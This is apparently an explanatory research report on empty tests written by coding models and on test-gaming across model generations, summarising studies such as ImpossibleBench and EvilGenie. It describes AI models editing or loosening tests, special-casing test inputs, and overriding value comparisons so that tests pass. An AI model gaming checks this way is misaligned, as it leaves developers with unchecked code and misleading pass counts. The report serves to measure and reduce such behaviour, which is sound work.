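# Do newer coding models still write empty tests? The evidence across model generations

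## What an empty test is, and how it differs from cheating on a given test

A coding assistant is a large language model working through a harness, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, which gives the model tools, files and instructions. Developers use these assistants to write programs and the automatic tests that should catch mistakes in them. Some of the tests that models write are empty, or vacuous, meaning that they pass whether or not the code does what it should. Empty tests raise the count of passing tests without helping to catch faults. A related complaint is that models cheat on tests somebody else wrote. A model told to make those tests pass may edit them, or may write code that returns the expected answers without doing the calculation. Whether newer models write fewer empty tests and whether they cheat less are at least two separate questions, so a figure for one can't settle the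 other.

### Three tests for one discount

A unit test is a short program that runs one small piece of a larger program, usually a single function, and checks the result. It does this with an assertion, a line that compares the actual result with an expected one. The source of the expected result is called the test oracle. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, illustrates the idea with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. If the function returns "no" for 1900, checking that answer requires knowing from outside the function that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. For most real programs, nobody has the right answers ready, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. Researchers call this the oracle problem.

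Now take a function that should take 20% off a price. Given 100, it should return 80. Its single working line computes price − price × 0.20. Here are three tests for it, each of which calls the function with a price of 100:

- The existence test asserts only that some result came back.
- The copied-formula test works out its expected value as 100 − 100 × 0.20, with the formula taken from the function, and compares the result with that.
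- The fixed-value test compares the result with 80, a number that a person worked out from the shop's discount rule.

All three tests pass on the correct function. All three also reach 100% code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing, because the function has one line and each test runs it. A line counts as covered if it runs, even if the test never checks the result.

Suppose someone later changes the minus sign to a plus, so the function returns 120. The existence test still passes, since 120 is a result, but the other two tests fail. In mutation testing, a tool deliberately puts small faults like this one into the code, one at a time, and reruns the tests after each. The mutation score is the share of faults that make at least one test fail. Suppose the tool tries four faults in the discount function: replacing the minus with a plus, replacing the multiplication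 with a division, changing 0.20 to 0.21, and returning nothing. The existence test catches only the last, so its score is one in four. The copied-formula test and the fixed-value test each catch all four.

That evidence doesn't distinguish the copied formula from the fixed value, but the copied formula misses the bug if the plus sign was already in the function when the model wrote the tests. The model then copies the plus sign too, so the expected value becomes 100 + 100 × 0.20 and the test passes on a function that raises prices.

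| | Correct code | Sign flipped after the tests | Sign wrong before the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function returns | 80 | 120 | 120 |
| Existence test | passes | passes | passes |
| Copied-formula test | passes | fails | passes |
| Fixed-value test | passes | fails | fails |

Mutation testing does not help with the last column. The copied-formula test again catches all four corresponding faults when they are introduced into the wrong function. One of those faults now changes the plus back to a minus, which repairs the function, so part of the test's perfect score comes from failing on correct code. Mutation score exposes a test that checks too little, like the existence test, but it is still perfect for a test that checks thoroughly against the wrong answer.

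In Mughal and Bilal's terms, the copied formula is an implementation-derived oracle. Its expected value comes from the code itself, so it can catch later changes but not a bug that is already present. The fixed value comes from a specification, a description of what the code ought to do. Mughal and Bilal add that two assertions can look identical but have different sources. If a model ran the faulty function and pasted its output into the test, it would write "equals 120", which looks like the fixed-value test but would miss the existing bug, as the copied formula does. Readers therefore can't always tell the two kinds apart from the test alone, and need to know where the number came from.

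Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, deliberately created this situation in real software. They took 145 merged pull requests (packages of proposed changes) from the open-source projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and inserted faults into the changed code, using faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then wrote tests for the faulty code without seeing the correct version, and the researchers ran each test on both versions. In 8.4% to 16.9% of fault-test pairs, depending on the project, the test passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. In only 2.4% to 4.8% of pairs did the test do the reverse and reveal the fault. In one SciPy case, the fault inverted a check for a missing setting, and the generated test asserted that an ordinary default call should raise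 an error.

A further 41.4% to 69.5% of the pairs passed on both versions. This is not a rate of vacuous tests, because each of those tests missed one particular fault and might well catch another. The study covers only one model, so it can't show a trend.

Part of the cause is that test generators treat the code as correct and repair or discard any test that fails on it. Given the discount function with the wrong sign, a generator would discard the fixed-value test, the only useful one of the three, or change its expected value from 80 to 120. Charoosaei and colleagues could count the fault-revealing tests only because they kept the failing tests that an ordinary generator would have dropped. Models can also treat the code as correct when they are only judging assertions. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), which tested models now well out of date, found that they recognised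 correct assertions less reliably when the code was buggy. In one example, the model rejected an assertion because the method, as written, returned −2.

### Forms of vacuous test

The existence test is one case of a larger family. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramBench*, needed thousands of generated tests for a benchmark in which models rebuild whole programs, and wrote 21 automatic rules to flag weak ones. Bromley, in *The Problem With Your AI Tests*, a developer's undated post, shows many of the same patterns in short code examples. The common forms, most of them carried over to the discount function, are these:

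- No assertion. The test calls the function with 100 and stops. Only a crash can make it fail.
- An assertion that is always true. The crudest version asserts "true". A near relative asserts that the discounted total is at least zero, which 80, 120 and 5,000 all satisfy; one of Bromley's examples does this for a 10% discount.
- A copied formula. The version above at least calls the function. In a worse one, the test computes the formula twice, compares the two answers and never calls the function at all.
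- A mock that replaces the code under test. A mock is a stand-in for some other part of the program. If the test swaps the discount function for a stand-in with orders to return 80, and then checks for 80, it has tested the stand-in.
- A branch that passes either way. Bromley's example concerns a refund: if it succeeds, the test checks the amount, and if it fails, the test checks that an error code exists.
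- A swallowed exception. A failed assertion works by raising an exception, the signal a program gives when something goes wrong. A test that catches every exception and ignores it catches its own failures too.

Mocks are a normal and useful tool, and a test that uses one isn't necessarily empty. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment function that may call a bank up to three times. The test replaces the bank with a mock that times out once and then approves the charge. A correct function stops after the second call, but a faulty one makes a third. Both report success, so the test can catch the fault only by checking the number of calls. The payment code still runs, because the mock replaces only the bank.

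A sound test can also become a copied formula by accident, long after someone wrote it. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) describes a case from its own project. A test compared a table that a program generated with one that a person had written by hand. Someone then deleted the handwritten table, which left the test comparing the generator with itself, so its 49 assertions passed whatever the generator did. A fault in the generator would now change both sides equally and the test would still pass, so mutation testing should expose the problem, unlike the copied formula in the discount example. The fix was to write out every expected value by hand.

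Some assertions are empty only in certain circumstances. *Doc2Harness* (2026), a benchmark in which models build harnesses, describes a test for the rule that a harness must not read files outside its workspace. The test asserts that the contents of an outside file never appear in what the harness sends to the model. A harness that blocks the forbidden read passes, but so does one whose broken reading tool cannot open any file. The benchmark pairs such a test with a positive control, a second check that the preconditions for a meaningful pass hold. If the control fails, the pass does not count.

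*ProgramBench* measures fairly directly how common these forms are, though for only one test-writing set-up. Yang and colleagues took the tests that an agent on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had generated and ran them against a dummy program. On average, the dummy passed 18.5% of a task's tests. After the researchers fed the results of their rules and of trial runs back to the agent, the figure fell to 3.7%. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) sorted 8,796 assertions from agents' tests and found that 14.87% to 19.84% were sanity checks, such as whether a value exists or has the right type. The existence test consists only of such a check, but a test can also start with one and go on to compare exact values. The share of sanity checks among assertions is therefore weak evidence of the share of vacuous tests.

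### Cheating on a given test

Suppose the fixed-value test already exists and a developer asks a model to make it pass. The honest way is to write the discount formula. Special-casing means writing code that returns the values the tests expect instead of solving the general problem, such as a function that returns 80 when the price is 100 and has no rule for any other price. A held-out test, which the model never sees, would expose this by checking that a price of 50 gives 40. Test tampering means altering the test and leaving the code wrong. The model changes the expected value from 80 to 120, deletes the test or disables it.

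Test-gaming is the broader term for getting tests to pass by any of these routes without doing the work the tests are meant to check. Reward hacking is broader still and covers scoring well on any measure used to train or grade a model without fulfilling the measure's purpose.

The two behaviours can overlap. A model that changes the check in a given test from "equals 80" to "exists" has both tampered with the test and made it vacuous. A study that compares the test files before and after the run would count this as tampering, while a study that inspects only the final tests would count it as a vacuous test. Some edits to tests are legitimate. If the shop raises its discount to 25%, somebody has to change the expected price from 80 to 75.

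A fall in one of these behaviours may not bring a fall in another, because they arise in different situations and have different remedies. Locking the test files stops a model from tampering with them, but it doesn't change the model or the tests it writes elsewhere. A model that can no longer edit a test may special-case instead. Reinforcement learning that scores a model only on given tests doesn't directly reward or penalise the quality of the tests the model writes itself. Held-out tests also check only the model's code, not its tests.

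The word "cheating" can also cover other conduct. When Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access, a panel of nine LLM judges (language models that read a run and label it) flagged from 1% of tasks for GPT-5 mini to 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the flagged runs had looked up the original program's source code, which breaks the rules but is neither test tampering nor a vacuous test. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks for the three models with the highest rates.

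### Incompetence and gaming

A model may write an empty test because it cannot determine the right answer, or only to get a pass. The file can look the same in both cases. Bromley describes tests with two passing branches as designed to pass no matter what the code does. The form is consistent with that intent, but a model that could not determine whether a refund would go through in the test environment could write the same two branches in good faith.

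An experiment's set-up can also be enough to make a model write tests that lock in a fault. In the experiment by Charoosaei and colleagues, the model had up to six turns to revise each test until it passed on the existing code and covered the changed lines. A test that locked in the fault met that goal, so it is poor evidence of an intention to deceive. Ning and colleagues found a similar pattern on 165 tasks that involved mocks. Coding agents, which can run and revise their tests, produced Java tests that ran and passed more often than those of models working alone, but their mocks did not behave more like the developers' own, and they detected faults no better. Extra time helped the tests run, up to a point, but did not make the mocks more faithful.

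Gaming is easier to establish with given tests, because an experimenter can make them impossible to pass honestly. Suppose two tests make the same call to the discount function, but one expects 80 and the other expects 90. No function can legitimately pass both, so a model that passes this impossible task has cheated. A model's hack rate is the share of runs in which it games the tests. Cheating is harder to establish when a model writes its own tests, since an innocent explanation is nearly always available. The evidence is then indirect, such as the model's written reasoning or a gap between what it does unprompted and what it can do on request. For example, Bromley reports that models tend to test only the ordinary case but are good at inventing unusual ones when asked. This suggests habit more than inability, though it is one practitioner's experience.

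An empty test leaves code unchecked whether the model wrote it by mistake or by design, and for a developer who relies on the test, that matters more than the cause. A January 2026 post on the software-development blog ploeh argues that tests work best when someone has seen them fail, which usually hasn't happened with tests that a model writes for existing code. The argument applies equally to both kinds of empty test.

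### The model releases

A model generation is a successive release in one developer's line of models, as when Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5. Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines run from least to most capable. Fable and Mythos releases with the same number are, in the case of 5.1, according to Anthropic, one model with different safeguards. The main releases from late 2024 onwards, with Claude Sonnet 3.7 older than any of the Claude models listed, are:

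- Anthropic: Haiku 4.5 (15 October 2025), Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025), Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026), Sonnet 4.6 (17 February), Mythos Preview (7 April), Opus 4.7 (16 April), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (9 June), Sonnet 5 (30 June), Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September), Opus 5.5 (22 September), Sonnet 5.5 (28 September), Haiku 5.5 (7 October), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November).
- OpenAI: o1 (17 December 2024), GPT-4.1 (14 April 2025), o3 (16 April 2025), GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.1 (12 November 2025), GPT-5.3-Codex (5 February 2026), GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March), GPT-5.5 Pro (23 April), GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (17 November).
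- Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025), Gemini 4 Carbon (10 November 2026), Gemini 4 Hydrogen (12 November), Gemini 4 Neon (18 November).

The release dates for o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks models. The dates for the Claude releases of September and October 2026 come from endoflife.date, which tracks software versions, and the November dates for OpenAI and Google come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). For Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, the report uses the date of a benchmark score on AI Stats, a score tracker, so the models may have been released on a different day.

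## Studies of the tests that models write

The most direct evidence on empty tests comes from studies in which researchers give models real code and examine the tests the models write. Three studies from 2026 do this on a large scale. Together they measure how many deliberate faults the tests catch, which checks are missing, and how many lines of the test files check anything. None counts vacuous tests or compares successive releases from one developer on the same tasks, so conclusions about model generations must rely on indirect comparisons.

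### Newer models and older test-writing tools

Early language models wrote so many broken tests that researchers built tools to guide them. ChatTester, one of the first, sent the error message back to the model whenever a test failed to compile. With this feedback, 34.3% more tests compiled and 18.7% more passed. Later tools added further steps, such as asking for a separate test for each path through a function. Most of the published results came from GPT-3.5, so it was unclear whether newer models still needed this help.

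Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026), in *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, ran four of these tools with GPT-4o-mini, then with DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. These models are newer than those used in the tools' original evaluations, such as GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, but all three are now well out of date. For comparison, they also used a plain prompt that showed the model a Java class (a unit of code that groups related functions, called methods) and asked for all the tests needed to reach 100% coverage. If the tests produced an error, the model received the error message and could try again, up to five times.

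The code came from six complete open-source projects, with 393 classes and 3,657 methods. The researchers used the plain prompt to ask for tests of a whole class at once and, separately, of one method at a time. They kept only the tests that compiled and passed, and measured their line coverage and mutation score.

The plain prompt did better overall than all four tools. With GPT-4o-mini and one method at a time, its tests caught 33.8% of the deliberate faults. With the same model, the tools' scores ran from 13.9% for TestSpark to 28.4% for SymPrompt. These are the plain prompt's results for all three models:

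| Model and prompt | Tests written | Compiled | Passed | Line coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, whole class | 3,232 | 88.6% | 50.5% | 33.5% | 22.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, one method | 12,158 | 84.3% | 53.4% | 50.0% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek V3, whole class | 4,608 | 82.5% | 61.9% | 38.9% | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek V3, one method | 19,922 | 83.0% | 65.6% | 59.8% | 46.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, whole class | 4,027 | 65.6% | 55.6% | 43.7% | 28.7% |
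| Llama 3.3 70B, one method | 13,239 | 79.1% | 57.3% | 52.3% | 36.5% |

Between a third and a half of the tests did not compile or did not pass. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that wrong expected values caused most of the failures among tests that compiled, and they also found badly configured mocks. A test with a wrong expected value is defective, but it does check something. A test with no real check would have passed, so a model could raise its pass rate by asserting less. DeepSeek V3 had the highest pass rate and, with one method at a time, also the highest mutation score, so asserting less is unlikely to explain its lead.

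That lead doesn't show that each of DeepSeek's tests was better, either. DeepSeek wrote far more of them, and 13,062 passed, against 6,492 for GPT-4o-mini. A test suite, the whole set of tests for a piece of code, catches a fault if any one of its tests does, so extra tests can raise the score, but they can also add nothing. When the researchers merged GPT-4o-mini's whole-class and one-method tests, the resulting 8,125 passing tests scored 36.6%. They then asked for one-method tests only where the whole-class tests had missed some branches. This produced 4,326 tests that scored 36.8%, so the larger collection caught no more faults. Many of its extra tests may have repeated checks made elsewhere, which would make them redundant but not empty. A suite's mutation score can't distinguish redundant tests from empty ones, because adding either kind leaves the score unchanged.

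The choice of prompt mattered about as much as the choice of model. Switching GPT-4o-mini from whole-class to single-method prompts raised its mutation score by 11.7 points. Replacing it with DeepSeek V3, still with single-method prompts, added another 12.2 points. The ranking also depended on the prompt, with Llama leading on whole classes and DeepSeek on single methods. DeepSeek may have had an unfair advantage, since its stated training data run to December 2024 and could include all six projects. Changing the model affected the older tools unevenly. SymPrompt's score fell from 28.4% with GPT-4o-mini to 16.1% with DeepSeek V3, apparently because it produced fewer tests.

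On one project, a library for the Binance trading platform, GPT-4o-mini's one-method tests ran 49.9% of the lines but caught only 15.9% of the faults. The gap might point to weak assertions, because tests that run code without checking the result would produce it. It could also arise if most of the faults were in lines that no test ran. A score limited to faults in covered lines would help distinguish these explanations, but Konstantinou and colleagues report only the overall score.

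The researchers also did not run GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 again on the six projects, so the study doesn't directly compare older and newer models. Elaborate tools no longer beat a plain prompt in the study, which fits the idea that newer models need less guidance. The pass rates show less sign of progress. The researchers report that the pass rate they observed for HITS, another of the four tools, closely matches the one originally published. The original HITS evaluation used three of the same six projects, but the comparison is rough because the earlier studies tested selected classes rather than whole projects. It gives no reason to think that tests had become much more likely to pass.

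The study also found placeholder content that is easy to mistake for empty tests. Depending on the tool, 3.9% to 6.2% of the generated files contained unrequested classes or interfaces, and about 10% to 30% of the unrequested classes were empty. One from DeepSeek held only a comment calling it a simple test class. These were unfinished helpers with no test in them, so their share is not a rate of vacuous tests. In several other cases, the model responded to an error by writing a new class meant to override part of the existing program. This is closer to a vacuous test, because if a test then runs the replacement, it does not check the original. The same problem occurs when a mock replaces the code under test.

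### Missing checks in tests with mocks

Ning and colleagues tested much newer models on a narrower set of 165 tasks, all involving tests with mocks. In the earlier payment example, the stand-in bank's prepared responses are a stub, and the check on the number of calls is a mock assertion. The researchers removed the mocks, stubs and mock assertions from complete test suites, left the ordinary assertions about the function's result in place, and asked each model to put back what was missing. The study therefore shows how much checking a model leaves out of a test that already checks something, but not how often models write tests with no assertions.

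The reference tests set a high standard. For the 59 Java tasks, the researchers started with tests from open-source projects and raised the number of mock assertions from 61 to 126. Only 30 of the 59 original suites contained explicit mock assertions. For the 106 Python tasks, the researchers wrote the reference tests themselves. A model that leaves out a mock assertion is therefore less thorough than a careful tester would be, but it is not necessarily less thorough than an ordinary developer.

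A script checked whether a restored test was faithful by comparing it with the reference piece by piece. For a mock assertion, it recorded which mock object and method the test checked, the arguments, and the number of calls. It ignored different names for the same object and different commands with the same effect, but any other mismatch made the assertion unfaithful. A sensible check that the reference did not contain would therefore count against the model, so faithfulness measures similarity to one good test and only partly measures quality.

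The researchers also measured whether the restored tests caught faults. They used a model to make five kinds of small change to how a function uses other parts of the program: repeating a call, changing a call's arguments, dropping a call, adding a forbidden call, or swapping the order of two calls. They kept only the faults that the assertions about the final result missed but at least one mock assertion in the reference tests caught, so the reference tests catch every remaining fault. A model's score is the share of these faults that its own tests catch. These scores are not comparable with the mutation scores from the Java projects above, which cover faults of all kinds, including those in code that no test runs.

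Six models each wrote tests in a single attempt, without a harness. The researchers then ran one of them, DeepSeek-v4-pro, inside Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, three harnesses that let it run and revise its tests. The Claude Code results therefore come from DeepSeek-v4-pro, not from a Claude model.

| Model or harness | Java tests passing | Java faults caught | Python tests passing | Python faults caught |
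|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.2% | 90.8% | 96.1% | 95.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 75.0% | 90.7% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 69.5% | 72.4% | 93.6% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 44.1% | 68.9% | 86.5% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 48.3% | 68.9% | 81.6% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 35.6% | 66.7% | 74.8% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek in Claude Code | 71.2% | 70.7% | 79.2% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek in OpenCode | 83.1% | 60.0% | 82.8% | 81.9% |
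| DeepSeek in mini-SWE-agent | 88.7% | 64.2% | 96.0% | 69.9% |

GPT-5.5 caught by far the most Java faults, though its Java tests passed only slightly more often than those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max. Writing tests that run and writing tests that check enough are different skills, as the harness results also show. Inside mini-SWE-agent, the share of DeepSeek's Java tests that passed rose from 44.1% to 88.7%, while the share of faults they caught fell from 68.9% to 64.2%. In Python, DeepSeek caught 97.5% of the faults without a harness and fewer with each of the three harnesses.

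Part of that fall may be because the researchers scored fault detection only on suites that passed. A harness that gets additional difficult suites to pass adds them to the count, and those suites may have the weakest checks. But the tests themselves also changed. DeepSeek reproduced 71.8% of the reference's Python mock assertions when working alone and between 36.6% and 46.5% in the three harnesses.

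One of the Java tasks shows how a model can weaken a check while repairing a test. The reference test requires the code to query a database for its version exactly twice. In Claude Code, DeepSeek first wrote a check for one call, which failed. It then changed the check to "at least once", and the test passed. The new check would also pass with three or more calls. Ning and colleagues suggest that coding agents may be gaming the feedback when they loosen or drop assertions like this. The edit fits that description, but a model unsure of the right number might make the same edit.

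Other checks disappeared with no failure to explain why. One reference test for MyBatis, a database library, checks that the code makes one particular call and never makes another. The restored test kept only the first check. It passed on the correct code, as the reference did, but also on a faulty version that made the forbidden call.

Models also wrote checks that looked specific but accepted almost anything. When they could not infer what value the code should pass to a stand-in, they often used a matcher that allows any value. In one Python test, the model made a stand-in return a series of ones instead of a realistic series of numbers with gaps. The test still passed because the assertion checked only the length of the final result.

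How often models leave out checks depends on the language as well as the model. Among suites that ran, the six models working alone checked the right method for 64% to 77% of the reference's mock assertions in Java and 67% to 90% in Python. For the rest, they left out the check or checked the wrong method. Even when they checked the right method, the arguments or the number of calls often differed from the reference.

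A separate manual analysis sorted the errors DeepSeek made alone and in the three harnesses. Alone, it mostly gave stand-ins the wrong responses. In the harnesses, the main problem was mock assertions, with errors in 66.7% of the Java suites and 81.5% of the Python ones. Completely missing assertions affected more than 44% in each language. The denominator for these percentages is unclear. The paper refers to 660 failures, but 660 is also the number of tasks multiplied by the four set-ups, and the percentages fit much smaller groups of 27 Java and 65 Python suites for the harnesses, and 7 and 16 for the model alone. They are best read as the mix of errors among suites that had errors, not as the share of all tests with a missing assertion.

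Doubling each task's time limit to ten minutes raised the average pass rate in the harnesses to more than 91% in both languages, but it did not restore the missing checks.

### Test files that print more than they assert

Both of those studies asked models for tests. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* examined tests that models chose to write while working on another task. Six models each tried to fix the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems reported in open-source Python projects. All six used mini-SWE-agent, whose default prompt recommended testing edge cases but did not require it. The researchers collected the new Python files whose names marked them as tests, then used fixed rules to count the assertions and the print statements that displayed a value from the running program. They did not count prints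 of fixed text, such as headings.

| Model | Issues solved (of 500) | Runs with new test files (of 500) | Test files, approx. | Assertions | Prints of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 372 | 418 | 1,470 | 2,159 | 8,462 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 371 | 310 | 630 | 466 | 1,382 |
| GPT-5.2 | 359 | 12 | 20 | not counted | not counted |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 317 | 488 | 1,760 | 1,527 | 9,758 |
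| MiniMax M2 | 305 | 493 | 2,560 | 3,115 | 16,885 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 300 | 442 | 1,620 | 1,529 | 7,709 |

Prints outnumber assertions by five to one across the five models with enough files to analyse. The ratio is lowest for Gemini 3 Pro, at three to one, and highest for Kimi K2 Thinking, at more than six to one.

The published totals also give a minimum for the share of files with no assertions. Gemini 3 Pro's 630 or so files contain 466 assertions, so at least a quarter of the files would have none even if no file had more than one. The same calculation gives at least one file in eight for Kimi K2 Thinking and about one in 18 for DeepSeek. It gives no minimum for Claude Opus 4.5 or MiniMax M2, which wrote more assertions than files. The true shares are probably higher for all five models, since one test file often holds several assertions.

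Whether these files are empty tests depends on how the model uses them. A script that calls the discount function with a price of 100 and prints the answer finishes normally whether it prints 80 or 120, so it is vacuous as an automatic test. But the model that wrote the script can read the output, notice that 120 is wrong and fix the function. The model is then the test oracle, and the script is a debugging aid, like the print statements programmers use. The script becomes a problem if it stays in the project under a name that marks it as a test, because it then adds to the count of passing tests and nobody is likely to read what it prints.

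The study supports the debugging explanation better than the other. The researchers describe the files as temporary, and they found that 70% to 78% of the prints displayed function results, intermediate values or parts of objects, which a programmer would want to see when debugging. They did not trace which outputs changed a model's next edit, or assess whether the files would still be useful alongside the finished fix. The five-to-one ratio is therefore poor evidence that models leave empty tests behind, though it shows that many files named as tests are not tests in the usual sense.

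Most of the assertions the models wrote were specific. Between 51.5% and 59.7% compared a result with an exact expected value, depending on the model, and another 17% to 23% checked a property, such as whether a list contains an item. An exact comparison can still be useless if the model copied the expected value from faulty code, which the counting rules can't detect.

Writing more tests was not associated with solving more issues. GPT-5.2 created test files in 2.4% of its runs and solved 71.8% of the issues, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. The researchers then changed the prompt for four of the models and ran all 500 issues again. When told to write at least one new test file, GPT-5.2 did so in 478 runs instead of 12. It solved 359 issues with each prompt, although 27 issues were solved only with the original prompt and another 27 only with the new one. When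 told not to write test files, Kimi K2 Thinking used 49% less input text and solved 13 fewer issues. None of the prompt changes made a statistically significant difference to the number of issues solved.

The experiment can't show whether the test files contributed little because they checked little, since models without new test files could still run the project's existing tests or check values directly from the command line. The uncertainty is also wide enough to include a real loss. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the plausible range runs from a drop of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Some of the new runs also used a different release of the harness or a different route to the model, so the prompt was not the only change.

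### Comparing one version with the next

The closest these studies come to comparing model generations is with two Qwen models from Alibaba, Qwen3-Coder 480B (July 2025) and Qwen3.7-Max (May 2026), which both did the mock tasks of Ning and colleagues. The newer model's Java tests passed more often, at 69.5% against 48.3%. They caught 72.4% of the faults, against 68.9% for the older model's, a difference about as large as the variation between repeated runs of one model. In Python, the gain in faults caught was clearer, from 79.4% to 89.7%. The models come from different product lines, one specialised in code and the other a general commercial model, so the release date is only one possible cause of these differences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 came out two months apart, and the gap between them in Java faults caught was more than four times as large as the gap between the Qwen models.

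Still, the Qwen figures suggest that a new model can get much better at writing tests that run without improving as much at writing ones that check the code's behavior. The harness results suggest a similar gap with the model held constant. A developer who sees more passing tests after an upgrade has little reason to assume that fewer of them are empty. Missing checks had not disappeared in the first half of 2026, since tests written by GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed faults that the reference tests caught.

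A fair comparison across versions would also have to account for how many tests each model writes. GPT-5.2 wrote only about 20 test files in 500 runs, so even if all of them were empty, it would have fewer empty files per issue than Claude Opus 4.5, though empty files could make up a larger share of its total. The same problem would arise if a later version wrote fewer tests than an earlier one. The number of tests can change easily. In the prompt experiment, a few added instructions took GPT-5.2 from almost no test files to at least one in nearly every run.

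Some of the runs needed for a better comparison already exist. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* took its runs from a public leaderboard that can list several models from one family, but used only the highest-ranked model in each. The same rules could be used to count assertions and prints in the runs of an older and a newer model from one developer on the same 500 issues, provided that both used the same release of the harness. Finding vacuous tests would take a further step, such as running each test against deliberately broken code. *ProgramBench* did this with a dummy program for tests from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and repeating it for the Sonnet models released before and after would show how the rate of vacuous tests changed across one line of models.

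## Independent experiments on models gaming the tests they are given

Few studies of model-written tests compare one version of a model with the next. Researchers have compared many more models on test-gaming, in experiments where the model must pass tests it is given. These experiments don't measure how often models write vacuous tests, and most don't cover model-written tests at all. They are still relevant because a model that weakens a supplied test to pass it might also write weak tests of its own, though researchers didn't test that link in any of the experiments.

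### Tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tests for cheating with coding tasks that are impossible to pass honestly. It takes tasks from two existing benchmarks and changes their tests to contradict the written specification. Some changes alter a single expected value. If the specification asks for 20% off, the test might demand 81 for a price of 100. Others keep the correct assertion and add a second that conflicts with it, like the earlier pair of tests that expected 80 and 90 from the same call. The researchers told each model to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if it found a flawed test. A model that follows these instructions fails the task, so the pass rate is the hack rate, which excludes failed attempts to cheat.

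The tasks were contest problems from LiveCodeBench and real open-source issues from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes to the tests. For the open-source issues, Zhong and colleagues ran each changed test against the project's real fix and against the unfixed code, and discarded any test that passed on either. The contest problems had no standard solutions, so they did not get this check. The final set had 349 issues and 103 contest problems, each in a single-value version and a conflicting version.

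GPT-5 passed 76% of the issues in the single-value version but only 2.9% of the contest problems, or about three of 103. On the conflicting version of the issues, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. Stronger models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI's models showed less improvement. The newest models in the experiment, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, date from August 2025, and both developers have released several generations since then, so these rates describe older models. Anthropic tests newer Claude models before release on its own, different set of impossible tasks.

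Models cheated in four main ways. They edited the tests, special-cased the inputs that the tests used, wrote code that gave different answers to the same call, or changed how the program compares values. The last method made a test's assertion pass whatever the code returned, even though the test file looked untouched. Claude Opus 4 classified the successful cheating runs on the conflicting issues by method. It classified more than 79% of the runs by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder as test editing, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of their runs.

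An edited test isn't necessarily empty. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was given a test altered to require the opposite of what a function in a machine-learning library correctly does, and it reversed the assertion. That broke an explicit instruction, so it counts as cheating, but the resulting test checks the right behaviour. The rate of test editing therefore measures how often these models changed a check they could not satisfy, but not how much the changed tests still checked.

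The wording of the prompt strongly affected the results on the contest problems. With either of the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and o3 passed more than 85% of the conflicting versions. The loosest prompt asked for code that passed all the tests, so passing them could count as following instructions, but the next loosest made no such request. The strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain any flawed test, and not to shape the code around it. With that prompt, GPT-5's rate was 1% and o3's was 33%. The prompt mattered less on the open-source issues, where a looser one raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. If researchers test two model versions with different prompts, the prompts alone could easily account for a difference in their rates.

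Hiding the tests brought the hack rate close to zero, but models then solved fewer of the original, solvable issues. Making the tests read-only avoided that loss and worked particularly well on Opus 4.1, which relied on editing them. But models could still write code that special-cased the tests. Zhong and colleagues also let models stop and flag a task for a human, which cut GPT-5's hack rate on the conflicting issues from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Opus 4.1. Allowing repeated submissions raised the average rate across models from 33% to 38%.

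### Solvable tasks with room to cheat

Most real tasks do have an honest solution. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, which they revised in May 2026, gave coding agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. Each agent worked in a folder that held the visible test cases and the script that ran them, and it could read and change both. Nine of the problems had incorrect tests or tests that accepted only one of several correct answers. The other 145 had no such fault, and the three commercial agents did the following on them:

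| Outcome, share of 145 problems | GPT-5 in Codex | Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Special-cased the tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the test files | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
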